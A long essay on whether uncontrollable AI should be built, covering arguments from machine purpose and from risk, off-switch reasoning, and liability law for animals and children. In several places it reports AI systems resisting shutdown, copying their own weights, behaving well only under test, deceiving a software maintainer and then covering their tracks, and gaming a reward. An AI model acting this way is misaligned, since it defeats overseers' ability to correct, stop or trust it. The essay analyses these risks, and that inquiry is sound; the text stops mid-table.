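# Should AI systems that escape human control be built? The argument from the purpose of machines and the case for continuing

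## What control over an AI system means, and two arguments against building what cannot be controlled

People who oppose building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that humans cannot control make two main arguments. The first is that a machine exists to serve human ends, and fails to do so once nobody can correct it or switch it off. The second is that a powerful system outside human control could do enormous damage. The two arguments often appear together, but they rest on different premises, and for some systems only one applies. Among those who want development to continue, some doubt the danger, some expect to solve the control problem along the way, and others think that stopping would just hand the technology to someone else.

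An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, using a very large set of numbers called weights. A training process, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, such as running programs or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only replies. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, though laws and proposals define the threshold differently.

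### What it takes to be in control

Writers on AI have worried about losing control for decades, mostly without defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this omission and defines control as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because such luck is not reliable. The definition also does not require power over some other thing, and such power may not be enough to attain a goal. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

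On this account, control has four requirements, all of which can be illustrated by a parcel company with a fleet of trucks. The company must be able to set goals and change them. If bad weather closes a road, the company cannot deliver as planned and has to send the goods another way, deliver late, or cancel if the alternative costs more than the job earns.

Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The office finds out where the trucks are and which parcels have arrived, decides what to do, does it, and then checks what changed. Much of the intervention is indirect because managers cannot steer the trucks themselves. The company sets rules and pays bonuses, and relies on the drivers to respond.

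The company also needs enough capacity to handle whatever disturbs its plans. Chin and colleagues take this requirement from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a system must have responses to match the range of disturbances it can face. A spare truck lets the company handle one breakdown, but if an earthquake stops most of the fleet, the company can no longer control whether parcels arrive on time. It must also respond quickly, since a manager who checks the map once a week will have lost many parcels before making the first decision. Capacity that the company's own rules forbid it to use does not help.

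Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. When a driver steals the truck, the company loses control of its delivery even though the driver has full control of his own plan. The same problem arises when a driver who earns a bonus for scanning each barcode at the right address scans the codes but keeps the parcels. The driver doesn't have to share all the company's goals. He may dislike its plans for growth, or want to learn the guitar, as long as his goals fit the company's where the two overlap.

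There is often a trade-off between capacity and alignment. A delivery driver who may choose his own route copes better with a closed road, but he also has more opportunity to steal the goods. Chin and colleagues do not claim that the trade-off is universal, and they accept that a part sometimes needs more freedom to serve the whole. But it seems to be a problem for AI agents. Customers want an agent largely because it can deal with things nobody foresaw, and the freedom this requires makes the agent harder to hold to their goals.

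### Losing the system and losing the outcome

Because goals come in levels, control over an AI system differs from control over what happens to the people around it. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote an environment in Amazon's cloud computing service, causing a regional outage of more than 13 hours. Chin and colleagues rightly count this as a loss of control, but Amazon stayed in business and society still had the internet. How far a failure spreads to higher levels depends on how much slack those levels have. Chin and colleagues use the example of the *Titanic*, which would probably have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank with five.

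In the reverse case, on this account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Suppose litigants submit more fake evidence from AI models than a court can examine, or a journal's editors receive more fake papers than they can review. Each model has done what its user asked, and the user could switch it off at any moment. The court still can no longer decide cases properly, because it has too much evidence to check.

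The definition with the widest official backing is much stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The report concentrates on active loss, where a system undermines the measures meant to oversee it, rather than passive loss, where people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens.

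The Kiro outage was not a loss of control by that standard, though it was a small and temporary one by the standard of Chin and colleagues. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* instead offers a graded scale, with a fifth level at which corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs at scale. It says people will probably lose control gradually rather than all at once. A graded scale seems more useful because it can include cases that have already happened. In the broad sense, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, constrain or stop an AI system, or steer the outcomes it affects. Someone who points out that companies have lost control of AI agents and recovered may simply have a different grade in mind from someone who warns that there will be no recovery.

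### The purpose argument

The argument from the purpose of machines runs as follows.

1. A machine has no ends of its own. It exists to serve ends that people give it.
2. People misstate their ends and change their minds, so a machine serves them reliably only while someone can correct or stop it.
3. Nobody can correct or stop an AI system that is beyond control.
4. Such a system therefore cannot reliably serve the ends for which it exists.
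5. Nobody should build or keep a machine that cannot reliably serve the ends for which it exists.
6. So nobody should build or keep an AI system that is beyond control.

This argument is a reconstruction, since no single author seems to state all of it, and some of those who supply the premises would reject the conclusion. The idea that a machine has only the purposes people give it goes back to Aristotle's treatment of artefacts, things that exist because someone made them. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies internet policy, similarly holds that a machine has no motive or purpose of its own, however intelligent it becomes. But the group uses this to deny the threat. It argues that a computer could act against its programming only if it became something like a living organism, and that more computing power does not bring that about.

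Chin and colleagues' account of changing goals implies that people need to be able to correct an AI system. They describe an owner who buys an expensive system and later wants something different from it. The owner may not want to pay for a replacement, or may have no practical way to turn the system off because it is running somewhere out of reach, so it keeps pursuing the old goal.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, comes closest to the conclusion. His essay *Control Inversion*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, argues that tools give their users power, while AI absorbs power as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, so a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating. This argument is more about power than purpose, and it concerns only very advanced AI, whereas the purpose argument would also cover simple machines,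 such as a lawnmower that its user can't control.

The lawnmower example shows a weakness in the argument from purpose. A machine that fails at its job is a waste of money, but people often waste money on machines without wronging anybody. To conclude that building a pointless machine should be forbidden, one needs a further premise, such as that its failure will harm other people. With that premise, the argument from purpose depends largely on the argument from risk.

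Reliable service may also not require the power to correct. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quoted in SciTechDaily, asks whether humanity will become like babies, "taken care of but not in control", or will refuse the helpful guardian and stay free. Such a guardian might serve human welfare very well for a very long time. A defender of the purpose argument has two replies. First, people who cannot correct the guardian are relying on luck rather than on a reliable machine. Second, people may want to choose their own ends, and the guardian would fail to provide that however well it cares for them. I think the second reply would be the better one if it did not abandon the argument about machines in general and appeal to the value of freedom instead.

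### The risk argument

The second argument does not depend on what machines are for.

1. Some AI systems have, or will have, capabilities that could undermine human control.
2. A system with those capabilities may use them in that way, because someone directs it to or because its goals conflict with what people intended.
3. People will deploy such systems where they have the access and the opportunity to do harm.
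4. A system that escapes control under these conditions may cause catastrophic harm that nobody can reverse.
5. Nobody should take a serious chance of such harm when they could avoid it by not building or keeping the system.
6. So nobody should build or keep a capable AI system that is beyond control.

The first three premises draw on work by Bengio and colleagues, who treat each one as uncertain and make no policy recommendations. The relevant capabilities include hiding behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans, and resisting people's attempts to regain control. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems could not combine these capabilities well enough to cause loss of control. That was before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

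AI systems can develop goals that conflict with people's intentions without malice on anyone's part. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one throughout training but differed from it once the coin moved. How much such an error matters depends on the setting. An agent with access to cloud computing may be able to start new copies of itself, while a customer service chatbot has no such opportunity.

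Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, is at the pessimistic extreme. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives its researchers' view that smarter-than-human AI will result in an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. The argument requires only that a catastrophe may happen, so its conclusion depends on how large a chance counts as serious and on what people would give up by not building. Someone who accepts every factual premise can still reject the conclusion because the benefits seem worth the risk.

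The two arguments also apply to different machines. A weak program could copy itself from computer to computer, do little else, and resist every attempt to delete it. It would fail the purpose argument's test because it has no master and serves no end, but it would threaten no catastrophe. A guardian of the sort Yampolskiy describes would pass the risk argument's test if people could be sure it was kind, though that would be hard to establish. Neither argument applies to a powerful system that perfectly obeys a malicious owner, even though such a system could be dangerous. Yampolskiy makes the related point that people in control may give contradictory or malevolent orders.

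### Not starting, stopping and discarding

Both conclusions contain the phrase "build or keep", which combines three duties: not to start building a system, to stop partway through, and to discard a finished one. Most campaigners are concerned with the duty not to start. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a way to prevent artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, from coming into existence. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* argues from the risk of extinction to a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Nobody can examine a system before it is built, so the case for this duty rests on forecasts. But nobody depends on the system yet, and the benefits lost by not building it are also forecasts.

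A developer who is halfway through building a system can test it, which makes the decision whether to stop easier for narrow systems. Jones (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, gives the example of medical imaging software, which has a clear task and measurable results, so engineers can verify and certify it. A general-purpose model has no single standard of correctness, so developers fall back on filtering its inputs and outputs, watching its behaviour and keeping people involved in decisions. Tests have also become less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority, along with the more basic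 job of defining a system's purpose. A duty to stop midway therefore needs a rule for what developers must do when tests leave doubt about whether a system is controllable. Many projects would have to stop if tests had to show that the system is controllable, but hardly any would if developers could continue until tests showed that it is not.

Discarding a finished system can mean ending work on it, withdrawing it from use, or deleting its weights. A company that withdraws a model but keeps the weights can bring it back the next day, and deleting the company's weights does not remove copies held elsewhere. People can make such copies by downloading or stealing the weights, and a model might also copy itself. Bengio and colleagues note that in at least one laboratory study, a model that had the opportunity copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to new servers, although the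 models they reviewed could not reliably complete the steps needed to replicate themselves outside the laboratory.

Discarding a system also requires some control over it. A developer that has found no way to make a system follow instructions can still delete it if it is locked in the developer's own data centre, but not if it is running on machines the developer does not know about. Nobody could fulfil a duty to discard a system that has escaped in this second, stronger sense, so the two arguments, whatever force they have, can apply only to the earlier decisions to start building it and to continue.

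## Whether a machine has a purpose it can betray

The purpose argument begins with the claim that a machine has no ends except those people give it. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Willem Fourie (2025) uses Aristotle's philosophy of artefacts to defend this claim for advanced AI, but he also concludes that an AI system may resist being switched off without being faulty. If he is right, people who want to discard such a system for failing its purpose need to explain which purpose they mean.

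### The oak and the bed

Aristotle, in *Physics*, separates things that exist by nature, such as animals and plants, from things that exist through craft, such as beds and coats. A natural thing has a source of change within itself. A bed can rot or burn, but only because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Aristotle borrows an example from Antiphon, an earlier Greek thinker. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not another bed. A carpenter arranged the wood into a bed, and it would take a carpenter to do so again.

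Fourie applies the same contrast to ends. An oak grows, feeds itself and reproduces, and these ends belong to it because of what it is. A bed is for sleeping on only because its maker intended that and its users accept that purpose. Fourie classes AI systems with the bed. Silicon conducts electricity by nature, but nothing in silicon tends towards answering questions or earning a high reward in training. The people who design, train and deploy the system supply those ends and have to maintain them.

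An AI system has more layers than a bed. Chips are the material for a data centre, the data centre is the material for a trained model, and the model is the material for a product that an organisation uses in its work. On Fourie's account, people may impose a different end at each layer, and these ends may conflict.

Aristotle says in the *Physics* that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature. This remark is harder to apply to AI, because ordinary timber contains none of the shipwright's skill, while a trained model contains a good deal of human skill, and an AI agent can write software, including software that alters AI systems. Fourie allows for this, and still counts a self-modifying system as an artefact because its ends came from outside. That seems right about the origin of the ends. But people also get their first language from outside, and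 nobody can take it back, so the origin of a system's ends doesn't settle who can change them now.

### From an imposed end to avoiding shutdown

Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity explains how a machine could resist its owner without having an end of its own. Something is hypothetically necessary if a given end requires it. A saw, for example, must be made of iron if it is to cut. The iron does not have to become a saw, and someone who doesn't want to saw anything doesn't need the iron. Fourie's example is a bed, which has to be stable, roughly level and the right size, but only because people want to sleep on it.

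In the 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. In Fourie's terms, the reasoning is as follows.

1. Someone gives the robot the end of fetching coffee.
2. Fetching coffee takes time, and the robot has to be running for all of it. Staying switched on is therefore hypothetically necessary.
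3. The robot works in a place where somebody may switch it off before it has finished.
4. The robot can compare different courses of action, and its training has made it choose those most likely to succeed.
5. Disabling the off switch makes success more likely, so the robot will tend to disable it unless something else in its goals weighs against doing so.

Staying on is an instrumental goal for the robot, meaning it matters only because it helps the robot get the coffee. Nobody told the robot to protect itself, and it doesn't need to fear death to do so.

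The fourth step has no counterpart in Aristotle's example of the saw. A saw needs iron, but the smith is the one who finds it. Hypothetical necessity specifies what an end requires but not who, if anyone, will provide it. Training enables an AI agent to do part of the smith's job by finding some of the means itself. Fourie relies on this when describing how a system can learn means that work well for the imposed end but that its designers never considered and would not want.

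A machine also gains more from disabling its off switch when its task is longer. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in any hour that someone switches the machine off. A one-hour task then has a 99 per cent chance of running to the end, so disabling the switch gains almost nothing. A 100-hour task has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100), and disabling the switch would raise that to nearly 100 per cent. This is presumably why Fourie suggests shortening the period over which AI systems plan.

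Philosophers disagree about how much the fifth step proves. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that it is easier to show that a means is useful than to show that an agent will use it. Money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that AI agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and that they care too little about anything else to hold back. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

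That answer shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent will do halfway through a long task. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a cyber-security test of Mythos 5, an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes how the model, while pursuing its assigned goal, invented several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This is a single incident, and it involved deception rather than an off switch, but the agent acted on a useful means to its goal rather than only identifying one.

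Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It models an agent that always picks the option with the best expected result by its own standards, and supposes that its final goals are random, so that no outcome is favored in advance. A goal counts as convergent if such an agent would more likely than not pursue it. Power passes this test in several versions. But in many situations an agent's options cannot be ranked by how much power they bring, and then the result cannot be used to predict its choice. The result is more informative when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, so the reasoning about the coffee robot probably tells us more about very capable systems than about simple ones like the robot itself.

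Fourie adds that unwanted behaviour can also arise by accident. In one of Aristotle's examples, a man goes somewhere on other business and happens to collect money he was owed. Similarly, a model's training, a user's request and a quirk of the computer network may combine to produce behaviour that nobody planned. Fourie concludes that developers cannot remove instrumental goals as they would a software bug, and should instead manage them by choosing the system's ends carefully and limiting what it can do.

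Fourie is right in one sense that the coffee robot has not malfunctioned, since it does what its training shaped it to do. But its owner wanted coffee and a working off switch, and Fourie grants that an artefact can malfunction relative to its makers' intentions while working as it was actually built. "Purpose" in the purpose argument can therefore mean either what the makers wanted or what they built into the machine, and the robot has failed only in the first sense.

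### Wiener's warning and Russell's principles

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw this gap early. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that machines necessarily stay under human control because nothing can come out of them that people have not put in. He worried mainly about speed, because people may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also retold W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

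Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire, and not a colourful imitation. By this reasoning, people can stay safe either by keeping the ability to interfere or by getting the purpose exactly right. Wiener did not say that nobody should build a machine they cannot interfere with.

Russell thinks the second way is almost always closed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that outside a laboratory or a game there is very little chance of stating human objectives completely and correctly. He therefore proposes three principles for designing AI:

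- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences.
- It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
- It learns about them from what people do.

In the 2016 version of the first principle, Russell adds that the machine has "no purpose of its own" and no built-in wish to survive. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because they may know something about human preferences that it does not.

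Russell uses "no purpose of its own" differently from Aristotle, though the phrase sounds Aristotelian. On Fourie's account, no AI system has an end of its own. That includes the coffee robot, which still disables its switch. So having only imposed ends is not enough to keep a machine under control, and Russell's design relies mainly on the machine's uncertainty about what people want. Russell also holds that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. This is a moral claim that assumes something about the moral standing of machines, and it does not follow merely because somebody made them.

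His principles also support the case for continuing. In 2016 Russell thought that solving the safety problem well enough to move forward was feasible, though not easy. He also thought there were probably decades to prepare for superintelligent machines, though few people would count on having that long now.

### Who has failed when a machine fails

Betraying people means breaking a loyalty owed to them. If an AI system has only imposed ends, it has no purpose of its own to betray, and it never promised to serve anyone else's. Aristotle's examples of mistakes in craft are a grammarian who writes something incorrectly and a doctor who pours out the wrong dose. In both cases the person made the mistake, not the pen or the medicine. By the same reasoning, if the coffee robot disables its switch, the people who gave it a badly chosen end made the mistake.

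*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) likewise argues that when present systems do not fulfil their purposes, manufacturers and operators modify them as they would any other tool, and that talk of independent agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities responsible. But this evidence concerns machines that people can still modify, so it cannot show that a system they can no longer correct is also just a tool.

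Other writers doubt that all of a system's purposes are imposed on it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) cites a well-known description of AI systems as able to "create and pursue goals", and holds that more and more of them seem to qualify as agents. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection. A toad's brain states have the function of detecting flies because toads with those states caught more flies. Likewise, a model's weights have whatever function helped reduce its errors in training, whether or not a designer intended it. On this view, the coin-collecting agent may be fulfilling its function when it ignores the moved coin, since going to the old spot earned the reward throughout training.

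In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe how a system can keep the purpose its makers gave it, even though knowing that purpose tells them very little about the system. A programmer trains a system to spot loans that borrowers won't repay, then retrains it to minimise the cost of its mistakes, since a bad large loan does more damage than a bad small one. Finally, the programmer lets it learn from the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise, but when the chief executive asks what the system looks for in an application, the programmer no longer knows. The programmer could answer "loans that improve the bank's health", but that would explain why the system looks for some feature without identifying the feature.

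In a further version, the system can also rewrite its own scoring rule, guided by a higher rule that the programmers wrote. Human beings still imposed the highest purpose, which supports Fourie. But that purpose has become so abstract that nobody could use it to check whether the system has strayed.

Blaming the makers also requires identifying who was responsible. In Daily Philosophy's *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI*, Yampolskiy says people can blame the designer when a tool fails, but no single party is at fault when an agent solves a problem in a way nobody wanted. Fourie (2026) similarly warns that instrumental goals make it harder to trace an action to a particular human decision. Fourie suggests that the law might one day treat some AI systems as legal agents, which would add a layer of accountability without replacing the developers' responsibility.

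The difficulty seems small, because courts already hold corporations responsible as corporations, and a company that releases a system knowing it may find unwanted ways to reach its goals has made a decision it can be held responsible for. But if the failure is the company's, the obvious response is to make the company pay or repair the machine, and getting rid of the machine needs a separate argument.

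### Four machines

Wiener's example of a machine that escapes its maker's control is a checkers program. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat its programmer with tactics nobody had foreseen, which was exactly what the programmer wanted. The programmer could still switch it off. Nobody can correct or stop a space probe whose receiver has failed, but if its instruments and transmitter still work, it can send back useful measurements for years. One premise of the purpose argument is that people need to correct a machine because they misstate their goals and change their minds. The probe's scientists have done neither, since its task is narrow and they still want the data.

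A machine can also fail while remaining under control. A saw made of soft wood moves as the carpenter directs but cuts nothing. Thorstad mentions an AI agent whose training rewarded it for having few unwatered tomatoes in view. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The agent failed its makers, but because they still control it, they can change the reward and try again. A defender of the purpose argument can fairly reply that the argument was never meant to cover such cases, since it is only against building machines that *cannot* serve reliably, and this one can after some repair.

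A toy robot might ignore its remote control and drive in circles until the battery runs down, and repairing it might cost more than the toy did. Nobody can control it while it runs, and it no longer does what it was made for, but a child who enjoys watching it does nothing wrong by keeping it. The robot has arguably gained a new purpose. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy. If an artefact's purpose comes from people, they can give it another one, and failure at the first is no reason to destroy it.

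The last machine is one whose makers want it to be autonomous. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, the historian Michael Bess imagines a robot whose designers gave it human-like motives. The robot repeatedly improves itself, faster each time, until it is far more capable than its designers. Bess argues that designers cannot have both real autonomy and firm control, because an intelligent and autonomous machine would get around any safeguard. Wiener saw a related problem with slavery, apart from its cruelty. Slaveholders want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

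When Bess's robot leaves human control, it does what its makers hoped for, so the purpose argument gives them no reason to stop. Bess still wants them to stop, because nobody can know beforehand whether such beings would be kind, indifferent or harmful, and if things went badly it would be too late. This is a very demanding version of the risk argument, since he would defer building them until people are completely certain that they would do no harm.

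### Whose purpose counts

An AI system may have no single purpose, and no one group of people to decide what its purpose is, because its developer, its users and the public may want different things from it. Aristotle gives some priority to the user. In his example, the helmsman knows what form a helm should have and tells the maker, who knows which wood to use and how to work it. If this holds for AI, a system that serves its developer against its users' interests has failed, even if it does everything the developer intended.

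Russell gives social media as an example. Companies build algorithms to maximise clicks or something similar. To do this, he argues, the algorithms learn to manipulate people so that their clicking becomes more predictable. This serves the developer's purpose but not the user's. The company can still switch the algorithm off but does not want to.

But the user cannot always decide what a machine should do, because its actions can also affect other people. A good helm would perfectly serve a helmsman who wanted to ram the harbour wall with passengers aboard. Russell accepts that some people are evil and that a machine should not help them. The open problems he lists for his approach include how a machine should act when its choices affect several people and what it should do when their preferences change. Fourie's layers have the same difficulty, since they show where ends can conflict but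 give no rule for choosing between them.

Most people who live near a harbour neither made the helm nor steer with it, so when the ship hits the wall, the helm has not failed any purpose *they* gave it. They have more reason to complain than anyone, but their complaint is that the ship injured them or put them in danger, so including the public moves the argument from purpose to harm.

### From failing a purpose to a duty to discard

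The same thing happens at the fifth step of the purpose argument, which holds that nobody should build or keep a machine that cannot reliably serve its ends. Aristotle's own idea shows that this "should" is weak because it is only hypothetical. A carpenter who wants to cut timber should not keep a wooden saw for the job, but the requirement disappears if she gives up carpentry or decides to hang the saw on the wall.

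A duty to discard an AI system would have to be stronger than that. It would have to bind an owner who has stopped caring about the original task, and a developer who is delighted that the system now runs itself. The fact that the machine no longer serves its purpose gives neither of them a reason to discard it. A premise about other people could bind them, such as that nobody may keep a machine likely to do serious harm to those who have not accepted the risk. This premise would allow the toy robot to be kept. Whether it would allow Bess's robot to be kept depends on how dangerous that robot is, which we cannot learn from the purpose argument.

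Even with such a premise, the argument justifies discarding a system only if nothing milder would work. The seemingly milder option of management, as Fourie describes it, requires some control over the system, because it means choosing the system's ends, restricting its actions and shortening its plans. A developer who cites Fourie in favour of carrying on can therefore defend keeping systems that resist correction a little and that people can still restrain, but not a system that is already beyond control.

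A defender's best reply is to concede that the probe can do without correction, because its task is narrow, but to argue that a general-purpose AI system cannot. Such a system is supposed to serve people across tasks that nobody has listed in advance, and if Russell is right, its makers cannot write down everything they want from it. They have to supply the rest by correcting it. The system would then need to be correctable as a saw needs to be made of iron, and an uncorrectable one would be defective from the day its makers finished it, however well it performed at first.

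This version of the argument doesn't depend on a forecast of catastrophe or on whether the machine has betrayed anyone. It applies to selfish developers as much as to public-spirited ones, because neither can rely on getting what they want from the system. I find it persuasive as advice.

The argument from purpose does not establish a prohibition, because people sometimes have good reason to use things they cannot rely on. A patient with no other treatment may take a drug that usually fails. A government facing certain defeat in a war may choose to use a machine that has a 60 per cent chance of doing what the government wants. Pointing out that the machine is unreliable would not change the government's mind, since it has already taken that into account. To show that the government must not take the gamble, one would have to appeal to the harm other people would suffer if the machine did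 something else.

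## How an escaped machine differs from an escaped animal or a disobedient person

People keep dogs and raise children, though they cannot fully control either and both sometimes hurt others. The law has rules about who pays when a dog bites someone or a child burns down a barn. An AI agent that escapes control is a little like both. It matters which comparison fits better, because people are allowed to destroy a dangerous dog but not a dangerous child.

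### Whether control is always good

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom, whereas most writers on AI assume that more control is better because it keeps people safe. People value self-control for its own sake as well as for its results. The Stoics considered it part of virtue, and audiences admire a gymnast's command of her body even though her somersaults have no practical use. Controlling another adult is usually wrong in itself, and slavery is the extreme case.

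Controlling some AI systems is good because it is a kind of self-control. If a hospital uses an AI system to pursue the hospital's own goals, the system is an extension of the hospital. Losing control of it would be a bit like getting drunk and losing control of one's car.

Humanlike robots are a harder case. Nyholm doubts that any robot will ever be a person, but thinks that a robot can still *represent* one, as a statue does. Erica, a robot made by the Japanese researcher Hiroshi Ishiguro, looks like a real woman, so wanting complete control over it would express a wish that is wrong to have about a human being. Nyholm is less troubled by Ishiguro's control over a robot copy of himself. Controlling a humanlike robot may be distasteful, but losing control of it may be unsafe. To avoid this dilemma, Nyholm mostly recommends not building such robots without a strong reason. One possible exception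 is Kaspar, a robot used in experimental therapy for autistic children.

A critic replied in 2023 that nobody wants complete control, only considerable control, meaning enough for the situation. On Nyholm's account, a person has the most control possible over a thing when it follows their wishes and they understand it, can monitor it, can intervene precisely and can stop it, all in the widest range of circumstances. Even a jealous husband who wants to decide whom his wife meets does not want to decide how often she blinks. Complete control over an AI system would also defeat the point of having one that can work things out for itself.

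This changes less than it seems to, because considerable control over another adult can also be wrong, as the jealous husband shows. The critic's second objection is therefore more important. Employers, teachers and army officers all have considerable control over other people and need it to do their jobs well, but their roles limit it. An employer may check an employee's work but not her religious beliefs. Similarly, the owner of an emotional support robot may make sure it is safe and actually helps, but probably should not force it to hurt people or destroy itself.

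I think this defeats the general claim that controlling people is wrong, which Nyholm had already qualified by saying that control over children can be good. It does not fully settle the case of a robot that really is a person. An employee agreed to the job and can resign. A child did not agree to be controlled, but parents are supposed to use their control for the child's benefit and give it up as the child matures. A robot built to serve would have neither protection. If it were a person, its position would be closer to a slave's than an employee's, even if its owner made only reasonable requests.

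The dilemma hardly arises for most AI agents. A program that runs in a data centre and repairs software has no face, and restricting it does not look like dominating anybody. Nyholm's argument is a reason to be cautious about Erica, but not a reason to leave that program unrestricted.

### A dog, a child and an AI agent

Suppose a dog slips its lead and bites a passer-by, a nine-year-old runs away from home and sets fire to a barn, and an AI agent escapes the computer system meant to contain it and wrecks another company's files. English law treats the first two very differently.

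Breeders have shaped the dog's temperament, and its owner may have trained it to guard a yard, but nobody gave it hunger or fear. It would want food and safety even without an owner. If it bites someone, its keeper may still have to pay. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful. There are a few exceptions, such as harm that was entirely the victim's own fault. Dogs are not classed as a dangerous species, so, broadly, a dog's keeper is liable without carelessness only if the keeper knew the dog had a dangerous trait that dogs normally lack or show only at certain times, such as when guarding pups.

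A keeper who loses an animal remains its keeper, and can still be liable for it, until someone else becomes its keeper. A person who catches the animal only to prevent damage or to return it does not become its keeper.

The dog may also be put down for what it did. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, an owner commits an offence if their dog is dangerously out of control. If the dog has injured someone, a court that convicts the owner must order the dog's destruction unless satisfied that the dog is no danger to the public. The court can also spare the dog on condition that the owner keeps it under proper control, for instance with a muzzle.

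The child has ends of its own too, and will grow up to question and change them. In England, the parents have to pay for the barn only if the farmer shows that they were careless, perhaps because they left the child alone with matches when it was known to start fires. French law holds parents liable even without fault. In England, the farmer could also sue the child, who probably has no money, but nobody could prosecute a nine-year-old, since criminal responsibility begins at ten. Nobody may kill the child for being dangerous, but a local authority may lock up a child it looks after if the child is otherwise likely to injure someone. It needs a court's permission to do so for more than 72 hours.

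The developer and the user gave the AI agent its goals, though it may have found the method that caused the damage by itself. Liability for the damage is less settled, because the developer, the company that deployed the agent and the user may each blame the others. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers harm to individuals and to their own property and data, so a company with wrecked files would have to rely on other law, such as contract or negligence.

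If the agent has no interests, meaning that nothing can go well or badly *for it*, people can confine or delete it without wronging it, and may only need to consider the owner's property. But they may be unable to confine or delete it. A vet only has to put down a dog once, whereas an agent that has copied itself may still be running elsewhere after one copy is deleted.

The law on tigers is a better model for such an agent than the law on dogs. A tiger's keeper must pay for the harm it does whether or not the keeper knew what that particular tiger was like, and a similar rule would stop a developer from pleading that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. The rule that the last keeper stays responsible would also suit an escaped system that in practice belongs to no one. It would work less well for stolen weights, because the thief would become the new keeper and the victims would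 have to find the thief.

But paying afterwards doesn't help if the damage exceeds the keeper's fortune, or if nobody is left to pay. Animal law partly addresses this. Under the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976, a private person in Great Britain needs a licence before keeping a tiger. The local council can grant one only if it is satisfied that, among other things, the animal's quarters will prevent it from escaping, and the keeper must have insurance against the damage it might do.

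This is a duty to show that one will stay in control before starting, and few people think it unreasonable. It is harder to apply to AI because a new model may be able to get out of a system that held the previous one, whereas tigers do not change much from year to year. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, which is not a concern for someone inspecting a tiger's cage.

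### What legal agency would change

One proposal is to make an AI agent itself answerable when nobody can trace its action to a human decision. Fourie considers this proposal using a typology that classifies agents as moral or legal, individual or group, and human or non-human. This gives eight kinds of agency, some much more widely accepted than others.

| Kind of agency | Example | Status, according to Fourie |
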